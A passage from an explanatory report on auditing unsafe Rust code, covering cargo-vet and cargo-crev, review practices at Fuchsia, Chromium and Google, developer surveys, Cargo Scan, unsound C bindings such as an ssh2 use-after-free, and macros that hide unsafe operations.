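The team corrected the documentation of 27 functions, involving 61 tags, and the Rust maintainers merged all the corrections. Two of the corrections removed requirements that were stricter than necessary. The tags could express the requirements of 96.1% of the 516 public unsafe functions the team counted. But the team had derived the tags from that same library, so the figure doesn't show how well they would fit other crates. The script only picked out suspicious cases, so more gaps may remain.

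Rust has not adopted the tags. *Pre-RFC* says that real projects would find them hard to use until the community had agreed on a safety standard and a set of keywords. The Rust Project has now accepted a goal, *Improving Unsafe Code Documentation in the Rust Standard Library*, that commits volunteers to auditing the library's safety documentation and drafting such a standard.

### Recording and sharing verdicts

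Many projects use the same crates, so one team's audit can save another team the work. Mozilla built cargo-vet, a tool that stores verdicts in a text file alongside a project's code. A record for the `bytes` crate might read:

```toml
[[audits.bytes]]
who = "A. Reviewer"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
version = "0.1.0"
notes = "One unsafe block; the assert in push keeps it in bounds."
```

Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two verdicts. "Safe to run" means that a developer can compile and run the crate on a work computer without it doing something unpleasant and unexpected, such as reading unrelated files or mining cryptocurrency. "Safe to deploy" means that the crate will not introduce a serious vulnerability into a product that handles untrusted input. To certify a crate as "safe to deploy", the auditor does not have to check all its logic, but must read enough to "fully reason about the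 behavior of all unsafe blocks" and of powerful operations such as file access. According to Mozilla's *Specifying Policies*, cargo-vet by default requires "safe to deploy" for everything except crates that a project uses only in development, for example to run its tests.

The notes are effectively optional and vary a great deal. Rust Digger reproduces one record in which the auditor of the base64-stream crate explained that its unsafe blocks skip length checks when copying data, and that he had verified by hand that the lengths always stay within bounds. Another record on the same page consists of little more than a statement that the crate contains no unsafe code.

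When a project updates a crate, cargo-vet lets the auditor read only the differences from an already audited version. This saves a lot of reading, but the auditor has to remember what the unchanged unsafe code relies on. For example, if the next version of `bytes` added `make_room`, the difference would be three lines of safe code.

A project can also import audits from others. Google began publishing its own in May 2023 (*Open sourcing our Rust crate audits*, 2023). With no central authority or default list, each project decides whose audits to accept. It can also trust a crate's publisher and accept the crate without reading the code, or exempt a crate from auditing altogether. One command adds whatever exemptions are needed for the check to pass. A passing check therefore means that the project has a policy for every crate, but some of the crates may not have been reviewed.

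Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues (2026) also complain in *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* that cargo-vet records approvals but does nothing to make the code easier to read. A plain approval doesn't show when a function is safe only if its caller behaves in a certain way, so a team may have to reread a crate that somebody has already approved.

An alternative, cargo-crev, uses a web of trust. Reviewers publish cryptographically signed reviews, and each user chooses which reviewers to trust directly and, through them, which others to trust. In *Supply chain analysis*, the security firm Trail of Bits finds cargo-crev more decentralised than cargo-vet but more work to configure, and unable to build on audits of the differences between versions. The sample output there, for memchr, a text-search crate with about 695 million downloads, shows three reviews across all versions and none for the current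 one.

### How organisations divide the work

About half of Fuchsia is third-party code, according to Legoktm's *RustConf 24/Audit Rust dependencies*, a set of notes from a session at the 2024 Rust conference. Fuchsia's engineers review all unsafe code in it and grade each crate's risk of undefined behaviour on five levels. The project's instructions for auditors describe them roughly as follows:

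| Level | Typical unsafe code | Where Fuchsia accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anywhere |
| 1 | Exceptionally well documented and justified | Anywhere, including code critical to security |
| 2 | May rely on undocumented behaviour that Rust could not change without wide disruption | Most of the system; this is the default limit |
| 3 | May rely on behaviour that Rust actively discourages | By permission |
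| 4 | Very risky, such as bare C bindings with little documentation | By permission, in few places |

Any trusted Fuchsia developer can confirm that a crate has no unsafe code. The other grades require a reviewer from a specialist group. The project picks one of these specialists at random to review changes to Fuchsia's own unsafe code. The instructions leave many decisions to the reviewer.

The engineers called one component "incredibly complicated". It supports asynchronous code, in which a task pauses while it waits for something and resumes later. Reviewing it took longer than reviewing crates that were ten times bigger and contained more unsafe code. The size of a trusted base and its number of unsafe lines are therefore poor guides to how much expert time it will need, and a tool or agent that reduces the number of unsafe lines may leave the code that is hardest to review untouched.

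Other teams do much less. Chromium's checklist for reviewing Rust crates used in Google's browser calls for one reviewer to look at every unsafe block. Spending more than a minute or two on a block is not a goal, and neither is writing down why the block meets its safety requirements. Reviews can be lighter still for crates by the Rust maintainers, Microsoft or Google's own engineers. Chromium's separate *unsafe Rust Guidelines* are stricter, and require crates in the browser's main process to be "safe to deploy" and have a risk level of 2 or lower.

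With ChromeOS's *cargo-vet*, ordinary developers check only whether a crate contains obviously malicious code or implements cryptography. Somebody "mildly familiar with Rust" should be able to skim 1,000 lines in under five minutes, without a deep understanding of unsafe code. This is a sensible filter for malice but not an audit of unsafe code, so a team that imports such a record should check which criterion it meets before relying on it.

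At the conference session, the small team behind SecureDrop, a system for sending documents to journalists, said it looks for a safety comment that makes logical sense. Google's reviewers also read the underlying operating system's documentation, which is how they found a bug in the networking crate socket2. At Google, a specialist joins the review of any change to a file containing unsafe code, even if the change itself is to safe code. A specialist would therefore review a change to `make_room`, as long as it was in the same file as `push`. Participants complained that there was still no proper guide to auditing unsafe Rust.

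Trail of Bits has since published part of what they wanted in a handbook chapter, which it announced in July 2026 in *Rust-proof your code with our new Testing Handbook chapter*. The checklist for manual review, *Rust gotchas and footguns*, draws on problems the firm's auditors have met repeatedly. It has seven entries for unsafe code. Auditors should, for instance, look for code that turns a read-only reference into one that permits changes, which is probably undefined behaviour because the compiler assumes that read-only data stays the same. The list helps an auditor find familiar mistakes quickly, but it can't replace working through each operation's contract, and the firm describes it as a starting point. It also has 20 entries for safe code, which suggests that much of a professional audit lies outside the unsafe blocks.

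### What developers know and do

The most detailed account of ordinary practice is *I wouldn't want my unsafe code to run my pacemaker* (2023). Höltervennhoff, Klostermeyer and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced Rust developers for about an hour each between October 2021 and August 2022. They recruited most participants by writing to people who had published unsafe code on GitHub.

All but one of the 26 developers had used unsafe code to call code in other languages, and most gave this and speed as their main reasons for using it. Eighteen tried to avoid it where they could. Formal policies were rare, and teams mostly relied on common sense. Ten developers wrongly believed that an unsafe block switches off some or all of the compiler's checks. The researchers saw no clear difference between these ten and the others in how carefully they wrote unsafe code, but worried that the misconception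 might put developers off using tools such as Miri.

Eighteen developers said they reviewed unsafe code more thoroughly than safe code, and twelve specifically checked that its invariants held. Another said his team should pay more attention, but admitted that "we actually don't do that very well". They were more relaxed about other people's crates. Sixteen chose crates by reputation, most often by download count, and eight mostly added them without any check. Nobody mentioned cargo-vet, which was new at the time.

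These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and the researchers warn against treating the counts as statistics. *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024), a larger survey of 285 Rust developers, found a similar pattern for dependencies. Only 24% often reviewed dependencies before adding or updating them, while 51% often considered the contributors' reputation. Reputation is a weak substitute for reading the code, as shown by the backdoor discovered in March 2024 in xz, a widely used compression library. The person who put it there had spent years earning the maintainer's trust.

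### How reliable are these audits?

Most figures for the time an audit takes are targets or recollections. Zoghbi and colleagues report that reviewing a new crate for a commercial product used to take them several days, and that Cargo Scan, their tool for locating risky operations, cut this to a few hours, but they call the evidence anecdotal. At Chromium's upper target of two minutes per block, one person would need about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, to review the 10,000 marked lines in the earlier million-line program if each were a separate block. Two minutes would leave little time to trace invariants through the surrounding modules.

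Audits miss errors. One developer told Höltervennhoff and colleagues about a bug in unsafe code that survived for one to two years, until a new compiler release exposed it. Another had found a mistake by a predecessor who was "basically an expert at writing unsafe". The gaps that Rao's team found in the standard library's documentation had escaped some of Rust's most knowledgeable reviewers, though the code itself was not necessarily wrong.

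There appears to be no published estimate of what share of errors auditors of unsafe Rust miss, or how often two auditors agree on the same block. Researchers could measure both by planting known errors in unsafe blocks and giving the same blocks to several auditors. Existing cargo-vet records are a poor substitute because they rarely show how long the auditor spent, so an approval after two minutes can look the same as one after two days.

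## How far do dependencies and C libraries widen the trusted base?

The web framework axum forbids unsafe code in its own source, but it relies on hyper, an HTTP library that contains unsafe code. When Zoghbi and colleagues set out to audit hyper, they found that it and its dependencies came to 30 crates with about 160,000 lines. Someone who writes a small web service with axum therefore trusts parts of a large body of code that they have probably never opened.

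### How common is unsafe code?

In September 2018, Rust's public registry, crates.io, held 18,478 crates. Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, compiled 15,097 of them and found the `unsafe` keyword in 29.4%. Among the 473 most downloaded crates they could compile, the share was 52.5%. They attributed the difference to popular crates more often needing speed or a connection to a C library.

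The average crate depended on 12 others. About 38% of crates had no unsafe code of their own but depended on a crate that did, and only 27% had none in either their own code or their dependencies.

A program can include an unsafe function and never run it, so Evans and colleagues also traced calls. They marked every function that contained an unsafe block, then kept marking the callers of marked functions until none were left. They could not trace some calls because the program picks the function while it is running. The share of crates that could reach unsafe code is 55% if all those calls count as unsafe and 46% if they all count as safe. The figure of "about half of Rust libraries" comes from this range.

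The researchers treated the standard library as trusted and stopped tracing there. If they had continued, nearly every crate would have reached unsafe code, since even `Vec` contains some. Reaching unsafe code does no harm if the library around it is sound, as the RustBelt theorem shows. The figure therefore measures how many crates depend on somebody's judgement about unsafe code, not how often that judgement is wrong.

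*How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, 2020) examined whether unsafe code was rare, simple and encapsulated. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (Paaßen, Giesen and Davi, 2025) reports that the earlier study found unsafe code in 24% of the projects it examined, and adds that 75% of unsafe blocks have at most 21 instructions. Short blocks are quicker to read, but as with the one-line block in the `bytes` module, their length doesn't show how well they are encapsulated.

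Both studies are now old. The newest count of the whole registry appears to be from May 2024, in the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*. Of about 127,000 crates with significant code, 24,362 (19.11%) used the `unsafe` keyword, and 34.35% directly called another crate that used it. The 19.11% share is well below the 29.4% of 2018, but the two counts used different methods and left out different crates, so I would not read the difference as a real decline. The number of crates with unsafe code rose from about 4,400 to over 24,000. The 34.35% covers only direct calls, so it can't be compared with the "about half" that Evans and colleagues found by following whole chains of calls.

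The two counts also differ on how often unsafe code calls other languages. In 2018 only 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to C, while the Rust Foundation found that most uses of the `unsafe` keyword were calls to code in other languages. One likely reason is that a few very large bindings can outweigh thousands of small crates. The crate with the most uses, `windows`, gives Rust programs access to the Windows operating system.

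Neither count includes the code that coding agents have written since. A single AI-written project can add a lot of unsafe code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which is itself AI-generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in the new Rust version of Bun before its release, and found that most of them could be removed.

### Counting unsafe code with cargo-geiger

A team that wants such figures for its own program can run cargo-geiger, which lists every crate the program depends on and counts the unsafe functions, expressions, traits, trait implementations and methods in each. Each count has two numbers, as described in docs.rs' *cargo-geiger*. An entry of 3/10 means that the crate contains ten unsafe items and the build uses three of them. The tool works out the first number by checking which source files the compiler read, according to docs.rs' *cargo-geiger 0.9.0*, so it leaves unsafe code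 in files that the build skips out of that number.

The tool also gives each crate a symbol. A padlock means the crate has no unsafe code and forbids it, a question mark means it has none but doesn't forbid it, and a radiation sign means it has some.

These counts don't measure risk. The `make_room` function that broke the `bytes` module contains no unsafe code, so cargo-geiger gives the sound and broken versions the same score.

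A score can also be misleading when used to compare two crates that do the same job. *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) compared two bindings to libgit2, a C library for Git. People wrote one, git2-rs, and AI agents wrote the other.

| | Agents' binding | git2-rs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe expressions, as counted by cargo-geiger | 6,448 | 3,336 |
| Unsafe blocks | 2,097 | 1,004 |
| Lines inside unsafe blocks | 2,911 | 3,497 |
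| Blocks with several unsafe operations | 0 | 400 |

The agents' binding is 93% more unsafe by cargo-geiger's count, but its unsafe blocks cover 17% fewer lines. The agents followed a rule of one unsafe operation per block, which raises the score. The rule may also make the code easier to audit, because each safety comment covers a single operation.

The tool's documentation describes the numbers as statistical input to an audit, not meant to show whether code is insecure. They are useful for deciding where to start. If an update takes a crate from 0 unsafe expressions to 40, somebody should find out why.

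### Tracing effects with Cargo Scan

Cargo Scan, the tool that Zoghbi and colleagues built, gives an auditor a list of places to look and a way to record the answers. An audit goes like this:

1. The tool searches the source code for effects, meaning anything a function does beyond returning a value. Some are unsafe operations, such as using a raw pointer or calling a C function. Others reach the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. The tool also flags the creation of a closure (a small function that a program can pass around like data) if there is a dangerous operation inside it. Changing a variable doesn't count as an effect, because Rust's type system already controls who may do that.
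2. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and attaches each effect to the function that contains it. Where a call could lead to any of several implementations of a trait, the tool combines the effects of all the implementations it can find in the crate.
3. The auditor reads the code around each effect and labels it safe, unsafe or caller-checked.
4. If the label is caller-checked, the tool uses the call graph to find every caller, and the auditor judges those too. When this leads to a public function, the audit file records that fact, and whoever audits the next crate has to check how that crate calls the function.

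These two functions, adapted from the researchers' examples, show the difference between the labels:

```rust
fn third_checked(v: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    assert!(v.len() >= 3);
    unsafe { *v.get_unchecked(2) }
}

fn read_file(path: &Path) -> String {
    std::fs::read_to_string(path).unwrap()
}
```

An auditor can label the effect in `third_checked` safe without reading anything else, because the line above it checks the length. The right label for `read_file` is caller-checked, because it might read a settings file or somebody's private keys, depending on the path. `read_file` contains no unsafe code, but Cargo Scan includes such functions because a crate can do harm without the `unsafe` keyword. *Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2026) mentions malicious crates, and crates like these may do harm this way.

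Zoghbi and colleagues describe a real case in which one crate relied on another to make a check that was never made. rust-embed lets a program include the files from one chosen directory. During development, it reads those files from disk through a function in a helper crate that reads any path it receives. The calling crate was supposed to keep the path inside the directory but failed to. An auditor of the helper crate alone would have found nothing wrong. If the function had carried a caller-checked label, the auditor of the calling crate would have known to check that the path stayed inside the directory.

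Fully auditing every dependency takes a lot of work, so Cargo Scan can also produce a default audit. It labels every effect in a crate caller-checked without anyone reading the code, which is the most cautious assumption. The effects then have to be assessed at the crate's public functions, and the auditor considers only the functions the program can reach. With all of hyper's optional features enabled, this left 17 of the 30 crates to review.

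The saving depends on the program, though. Another team that calls different functions in the same dependency will have more to review, whereas it could reuse a full audit unchanged.

Google has a similar tool for Go, called Capslock, and the Rust Foundation's *2025 in Review* lists experimental Rust tools built as part of that project.

### How much code is left to read?

Zoghbi and colleagues ran Cargo Scan on the 10,000 most downloaded crates as of October 2025. It found no effects in 3,434 of them and fewer than ten in another 2,778. About 3% of the crates, or around 300, held about 85% of the effects. This is encouraging for shared audits, since a careful audit of each of these crates could serve everyone who uses that version.

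The researchers' claim that nobody needs to audit the 3,434 crates by hand seems too strong. They analysed each crate on its own for this count, so a crate with no effects of its own may still call a dependency that has many. Cargo Scan also doesn't yet analyse build scripts, which are programs that a crate can run on the developer's computer during compilation.

They then audited hyper in two ways. The first was a full audit of the seven crates in its default build. On average, 30.8% of the effects in a crate were caller-checked, and judging one of those required looking at 3.1 places in the code, including the effect itself. Only 5.2% of public functions passed responsibility on to other crates. Most effects could therefore be judged from the function containing them, but an auditor who looked no further would have been guessing on almost a third.

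The second audit covered all 30 crates and started from default audits. The researchers report the share of a crate's code that they had to read as a median of 0.2% in the abstract, a median of 0.4% in the results section, and a mean of 13.1%. They don't explain why the medians differ, but the difference hardly matters. Cargo Scan left 13 of the 30 crates out of the review entirely, so the median was bound to be very low. The mean is far higher because a few crates needed a lot of reading.

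The median is therefore a bad guide to the total work. At 0.4%, auditors would have to read 640 of the 160,000 lines. But hyper alone had 1,453 lines to read, and its dependency bytes (a library for handling data buffers, not the example module of the same name) had another 1,425. The mean doesn't give the total either, because it counts a tiny crate as heavily as a huge one.

If the 13 omitted crates count as zero in the mean, the other 17 must average about 23%. Zoghbi and colleagues report that the crates with the highest percentages were mainly those that other crates reuse most. So the tool lets auditors skip nearly all the code in crates that do little, but they may still have to read a quarter or more of the most reused crates.

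The audit method also made a large difference. For the seven crates audited both ways, the average was 28.1% with full audits and 12.4% with default audits.

All these percentages approximate what an auditor reads. The researchers counted every line of any function that contained an effect needing a human verdict. This method is better than counting only the unsafe lines, but it leaves out the rest of the module. In the example `bytes` module, it would count the five lines of `push` but not `make_room`, which only changes a number. Changing a number is not an effect, so Cargo Scan would not show `make_room` to the auditor. For crates that keep safety invariants in private fields, the true amount of reading must be higher than these figures.

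### Why a binding to C is the hardest case

A C library belongs to the trusted base in full, and so does the Rust code that connects it to the program.

A binding usually consists of two crates. One, with a name ending in `-sys`, declares the C library's functions and types, and a tool normally generates it from the C source. Every direct call to this crate needs unsafe code, so the second crate wraps it in an interface for safe code. In the scan of the 10,000 most downloaded crates, 379 declared foreign functions, and 190 of those were not `-sys` crates.

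The authors of the second crate have the difficult job. A C library comes with rules about how to use it, and C's types express few of them. Some of the rules are in the documentation and others only in the source code. The binding has to restate each rule in Rust's types, so that the compiler will reject any program that breaks it:

| Rule of the C library | Rust interface that enforces it |
|---|---|
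| The caller must release this object with a particular function | A type that owns the object and calls that function automatically |
| This text stays valid as long as the session exists | A reference that borrows from the session |
| This text stays valid only until the next call | A copy of the text, or a borrow that blocks the next call |
| Only one thread at a time may use this object | A type that threads cannot share, or a lock around the object |

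Rust's standard types are often unsuitable for memory that a C library manages. `Box`, for instance, would return the memory to Rust's allocator instead of passing it to the C library's own clean-up function. An ordinary read-only reference can be wrong even when the memory is valid, because the C library may keep its own pointer to the data and change it while the compiler assumes it is fixed.

Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues give examples of rules that are harder still. libgit2 uses one C type for lists of strings. The caller must release the strings in a list that a function returns, but keeps ownership of the strings in a list it passes in, so the C type needs two Rust types. In the video library ffmpeg, a function that stores text in a dictionary normally copies it, but if the caller sets a certain flag, the dictionary takes ownership of the caller's text and releases it later. The researchers'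 binding replaces this function with two Rust functions and hides the flag.

### Reading freed memory from safe code

The crate ssh2 is a binding to libssh2, a C library for SSH, the protocol that people use to log in to remote computers. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, a study of AI agents as auditors, show that a short program can misuse version 0.9.7 of it. The program below makes the same calls as theirs:

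```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
use std::net::TcpStream;

fn main() {
    let server = TcpStream::connect("example.org:22").unwrap();
    let mut session = ssh2::Session::new().unwrap();
    session.set_tcp_stream(server);
    session.handshake().unwrap();

    let first = session.auth_methods("alice").unwrap();
    let _again = session.auth_methods("alice").unwrap();
    println!("{first}"); // prints from the freed buffer
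}
```

The first four lines of `main` connect to a server. `auth_methods` then asks the server which ways of logging in it accepts, and the answer is a piece of text such as "publickey,password". After that:

1. On the first call, libssh2 stores the answer in a buffer of its own and returns the buffer's address. The binding turns this address into a Rust string reference, `first`.
2. On the second call, libssh2 frees that buffer. `first` still holds the old address.
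3. The last line prints whatever is at that address now. It may be the old text, or it may be something else that the program has since put there, such as a password.

The compiler accepts all this because of how the binding declares the function. In docs.rs' *ssh2 0.9.5*, a slightly earlier release, the declaration is:

```rust
pub fn auth_methods(&self, username: &str) -> Result<&str, Error>
```

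`&self` means the function borrows the session read-only. Rust treats the returned text as borrowed from the session too, so the program may use it as long as the session exists and nothing borrows the session exclusively. The second call is also a read-only borrow, and any number of those can overlap. The binding therefore declares the second rule in the table above, but libssh2 follows the third.

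Changing the method to take `&mut self` wouldn't fully fix the bug. Each call would borrow the session exclusively, and the compiler would reject the program above because `first` would still be in use when the second call began. But a program can clone a `Session`, and the compiler tracks each copy separately even though both refer to the same libssh2 session. The program could get the text from one copy, make the second call on the other, and have the same bug.

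`Session` also contains a lock that lets only one call run at a time, but this doesn't help either, because the function releases the lock when it returns and the program reads the text later. A sound repair is to copy the text into a Rust `String` before releasing the lock. The copy takes almost no time compared with sending a message over a network.

To catch this, an auditor would have had to read the C code, which shows that the next call frees the buffer. The unsafe block in `auth_methods` creates a reference from an address, so the auditor has to confirm that the memory will stay valid for as long as the reference does. The libssh2 manual page describes the list only as "internally managed by libssh2", which makes clear who frees the memory but not when. That wording dates from a bug report in which a user complained that callers had to free the text themselves (libssh2, 2007). A maintainer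 replied that they should not, pointed to a new sentence in the manual and closed the report as invalid. A second ticket with the same complaint was closed as fixed (libssh2, 2015).

Cargo Scan would have pointed the auditor to `auth_methods` because it calls C. An auditor who trusted the manual would probably have labelled the function safe, and nobody would have reviewed the calls to it in `main`. If the auditor had labelled it caller-checked instead, both calls would have come up for review and somebody might have noticed the problem, but the function would still be unsound.

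### How often bindings go wrong

The ssh2 bug is not an isolated case. McCormack and colleagues found 46 instances of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 Rust libraries that call foreign functions, according to Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues. *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation* (2024) reports on interviews with 19 Rust developers and a survey with 160 valid responses. Most participants used unsafe code to call foreign functions, and they said several ways of sharing data between pointers and between threads made this difficult.

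Momeu and Sen list other rules that bindings break. For example, a C library may call back into a Rust function after the data that function needs is gone, or a binding may wrongly declare that threads can share an object. The ssh2 source makes a declaration of this kind by marking its session type as `Send`. A comment there says this is known to be safe because of how libssh2 and the crate use the session, but it doesn't describe that use. The declaration may well be correct, but an auditor would have to check the C code to find out.

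In *Crustify*, Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues try to reduce the risk by writing the hardest unsafe code once, in a shared library called ffibox. Its types behave like `Box`, `Arc` and `Vec`, but they use the C library's functions to release and copy objects and never create an ordinary Rust reference to memory that C might change. An auditor reviewing a binding built on ffibox only has to check a fixed set of claims about each type, such as which C function releases it.

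These claims can still be wrong. When AI agents used ffibox to write bindings for parts of libgit2 and ffmpeg, other agents reviewed the work and found and fixed defects that let Rust code cause undefined behaviour, 8 in the libgit2 bindings and 13 in the ffmpeg bindings. The design gives a reviewer less to read, but it doesn't provide the knowledge of the C library that ssh2's developers lacked.

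Even a perfect binding does not fix bugs in the C library itself. Balasubramanian (2026) recorded a missing length check in libssh2 that lets a malicious server make a client read past the end of a buffer. Julia's *JLSEC 2026 1088* (2026) describes a worse flaw in the same library that lets a malicious server overwrite memory in any client that connects to it, before the client logs in. A Rust program that connects through the ssh2 crate with an affected version of libssh2 is exposed to that attack, even if every unsafe block in the program and its crates is correct.

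## How do macros and generated code hide unsafe operations?

An auditor can at least find the ssh2 crate's unsafe blocks by searching its source code for the word `unsafe`. This search misses code that exists only during compilation. A macro generates code at compile time, and it can add an unsafe block or a call to a C function to a crate whose source files contain neither.

### What the reviewer reads and what the compiler checks

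Rust programmers use macros all the time. `println!`, which prints text, is one, and a line such as `#[derive(Clone)]` above a type calls another, which writes a function for duplicating values of that type. The compiler deals with macros in stages:

1. It parses the source files. At this point the body of a macro is only a sequence of words and symbols.
2. It replaces each macro call with the code that the macro produces, and repeats this until no calls are left. This is macro expansion.
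3. It looks for anything that the crate's settings prohibit, such as unsafe code in a crate with `forbid(unsafe_code)`.
4. It checks types and ownership, and confirms that every unsafe operation is inside an unsafe block.

Human reviewers and cargo-geiger read the source code before macros are expanded. Cargo Scan does too, unless the user asks it to expand them first. ffimap, a scanner that Momeu and colleagues built alongside Crustify, counts after type checking, so its counts include code generated by macros.

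A program's source code can differ a lot from its macro-expanded form. The Rust Project's *rustc_middle/lint.rs*, a page of the compiler's own source code, shows macros expanded. On one type there, a single `derive` line naming eight traits expands to well over a hundred lines. These include an `unsafe impl`, which promises that cloning the value amounts to copying its bytes. The compiler's developers wrote that macro, and the program already depends on the compiler being correct, but a macro from an ordinary crate can make such promises too.

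### An unsafe block inside the macro

Suppose a library called `quick` offers this macro, and a program uses it:

```rust
// In the library `quick`
#[macro_export]
macro_rules! third {
    ($list:expr) => {{
        let list: &[u8] = $list;
        unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(2) }
    }};
}

// In the program
fn main() {
    let prices = [10u8, 20];
    println!("{}", quick::third!(&prices));
}
```

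`$list` stands for whatever expression the caller supplies. After the compiler expands `third!`, the last line of `main` reads:

```rust
println!("{}", {
    let list: &[u8] = &prices;
    unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(2) }
});
```

The list has two items, so the program reads past its end, and the program's own file never mentions `unsafe`.

A library function that contains an unsafe block also hides the keyword from its caller, but the block stays in the library's module, where an audit of that module covers it. A macro's unsafe block expands into the calling module, in another crate. Code there can use only what the library makes public, so an author whose macro needs an internal field has to make that field public, and privacy no longer protects its invariant.

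Rust also has no way to mark such a macro as unsafe to call. One participant in the forum thread *Do we need `unsafe` macros?* points out that a macro, unlike a function, has no signature that declares its interface, so its author has to document the conditions for calling it safely.

### The caller's code inside the macro's unsafe block

In the next example, the unsafe function `write_port` sends one byte to a device, and the library's author has confirmed that it is harmless for every possible byte.

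```rust
// In the library `port`
#[macro_export]
macro_rules! send {
    ($value:expr) => {
        unsafe { $crate::write_port($value) }
    };
}

// In the program
fn report(address: *const u8) {
    port::send!(*address);
}
```

The macro call expands to `unsafe { port::write_port(*address) }`. The compiler accepts the caller's raw-pointer read because the macro's `unsafe` block surrounds it. If `address` is invalid, that read causes undefined behaviour, even though the caller wrote it without `unsafe`. The Rust Project's compiler tests include a similar macro named `evil!`.

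The macro's author can prevent this by evaluating the expression first:

```rust
($value:expr) => {{
    let value = $value;
    unsafe { $crate::write_port(value) }
}};
```

Now `*address` is outside the unsafe block, and the compiler rejects `report` until its author adds an unsafe block there. Clippy, the Rust Project's collection of extra checks, has a check for macros that need this repair. The check's documentation, reproduced in Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.MACRO_METAVARS_IN_UNSAFE* (2025), recommends moving the caller's expression outside the macro's unsafe block.

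The check works on expanded code, so it misses a macro that nobody calls in the crate that defines it. According to a comment in the Rust Project's source code, it also gives no warning if the macro repeats the expression outside the unsafe block. That makes sense for the problem above, because the compiler would reject `*address` in the copy outside the block. But a macro that uses `$list` once in a length check and again in an unchecked read runs the caller's code twice, and the second run might return a shorter list. Evaluating the expression once, before both steps, also removes this danger.

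### When `forbid(unsafe_code)` catches it

Macros like these two consist of patterns and replacements. A procedural macro is a program that the compiler runs to generate code. For both kinds, the result of `forbid(unsafe_code)` depends mostly on which crate the macro came from:

| Where the unsafe code comes from | Does the crate's `forbid` setting reject it? |
|---|---|
| A macro that the crate defines and uses itself | Yes |
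| A macro that the crate defines but only other crates use | No |
| A pattern macro from another crate | No |
| A procedural macro | Usually not |

The top row follows from the compiler's tests. In Fuchsia's copy of one test, the compiler reports an unsafe block and points to the macro call that produced it.

The exemption for other crates' macros is deliberate. japaric (2018), in *#[deny] in expansion of proc macro is ignored* reported that a procedural macro's output could break a rule without causing an error. Another Rust developer, Alex Crichton, replied that this was intentional and quoted a comment in the compiler's source code: if code comes from a macro that the crate's authors didn't write, "there's nothing this crate can do about it". japaric was partly pleased, because his macros no longer broke the builds of users who had prohibited unsafe code, though those users presumably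 wanted to know about it.

The same rule was still in the compiler in November 2026. Individual checks can be exempt from it, but the check for unsafe code does not appear to be. Some macros in the standard library have a separate exemption, `allow_internal_unsafe`. According to the Rust Project's tests, a crate with `forbid` may not define a macro that uses this exemption.

Both crates in the `third!` example could therefore start with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` and still compile. Nothing in `quick` expands the macro, so the compiler finds no unsafe block. In the program, the block comes from another crate's macro, so the compiler doesn't report it. A plain text search for `unsafe` would find it in `quick`.

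The setting does sometimes reject a procedural macro's output. *forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word*, a developer's blog post, describes a project that had to permit unsafe code in a few files because a macro from the linkme crate writes a `link_section` attribute, which controls where data goes in the finished program. The compiler uses the source location attached to code to determine where it came from, and a procedural macro can attach the caller's location to its output. That may explain the rejection, though the post gives only the attribute as the cause.

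If a macro's output tries to relax the setting for unsafe code, the compiler stops with an error, as another test by the Rust Project shows. The compiler accepts a macro whose output contains the same unsafe block but doesn't refer to the setting.

### Operations that gained a mark in 2024

Rust releases a new edition of the language every few years, and each crate chooses which one to use. The 2024 edition requires the `unsafe` keyword for some operations that previously didn't need it. An attribute that can cause undefined behaviour, such as `no_mangle`, now needs the keyword, as in `#[unsafe(no_mangle)]`. Declarations of C functions now go in a block that begins `unsafe extern`. Even an unused declaration can cause undefined behaviour, according to the Rust Project's *Static MISSING_UNSAFE_ON_EXTERN*.

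A text search now finds these operations in crates that use the new edition, but macros can still introduce them without the mark. According to the Rust Project's *rustc_attr_parsing/safety.rs*, the compiler decides whether an attribute needs the mark based on the edition of the code where the attribute's name was written. A macro from a crate on an older edition can therefore put a bare `no_mangle` into a program that uses the 2024 edition.

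The `forbid` setting also has gaps. In the Rust Project's *rustc_lint/builtin.rs*, the check rejects a block of C declarations only if it is marked `unsafe`, so an older crate with an unmarked block passes. The check also used to rely on a handwritten list of attributes that omitted `naked`, which is used for functions written entirely in assembly language. *Move logic for emitting UNSAFE_CODE for unsafe attributes to attr parsing* (JonathanBrouwer, 2026) replaced the list with a rule that covers every unsafe attribute. The Rust maintainers merged the change on 13 June 2026.

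An attribute can be a procedural macro, and its author can't yet require callers to write `unsafe`. The Rust Project's *proc-macro-unsafe.stderr*, a test file from January 2026, shows the compiler rejecting the keyword on such an attribute as unnecessary.

### Programs that run during the build

Procedural macros and build scripts run on the developer's computer during compilation, with the developer's permissions. Either can read files or open network connections. As Zoghbi and colleagues explain, the rust-embed crate's procedural macro legitimately reads a chosen directory during a release build. A malicious macro could just as easily read private keys, using only safe code, before the program runs.

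A build script can also write Rust code. It saves a file in a temporary directory, and one line in the crate's source includes it:

```rust
include!(concat!(env!("OUT_DIR"), "/bindings.rs"));
```

Many bindings generate their C declarations during the build, in a file that the crate then includes. The file isn't in the repository, so someone who reviews only the repository never reads it. Its contents may depend on the operating system or the installed version of a C library, so two developers can build different code from the same source. `forbid(unsafe_code)` applies to the included file because the compiler treats it as the crate's own code.

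Generated code can also undermine unsafe code without containing any. Programmers often write `#[derive(Deserialize)]`, from the serde library, above a type so that a program can load its values from a file. A reviewer sees only that line, but it generates a new constructor for the type. Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.UNSAFE_DERIVE_DESERIALIZE* (2025), also a copy of Clippy's documentation, warns that this constructor may break rules that the type's other constructors enforce. Suppose a type holds a list and a position, and an unsafe method relies on the position being inside the list. The generated constructor accepts any position in the file, so an attacker who supplies the file can choose one far past the end of the list. Making the fields private doesn't prevent this, because the generated code is in the same module as the type.

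### How much do scanners miss?

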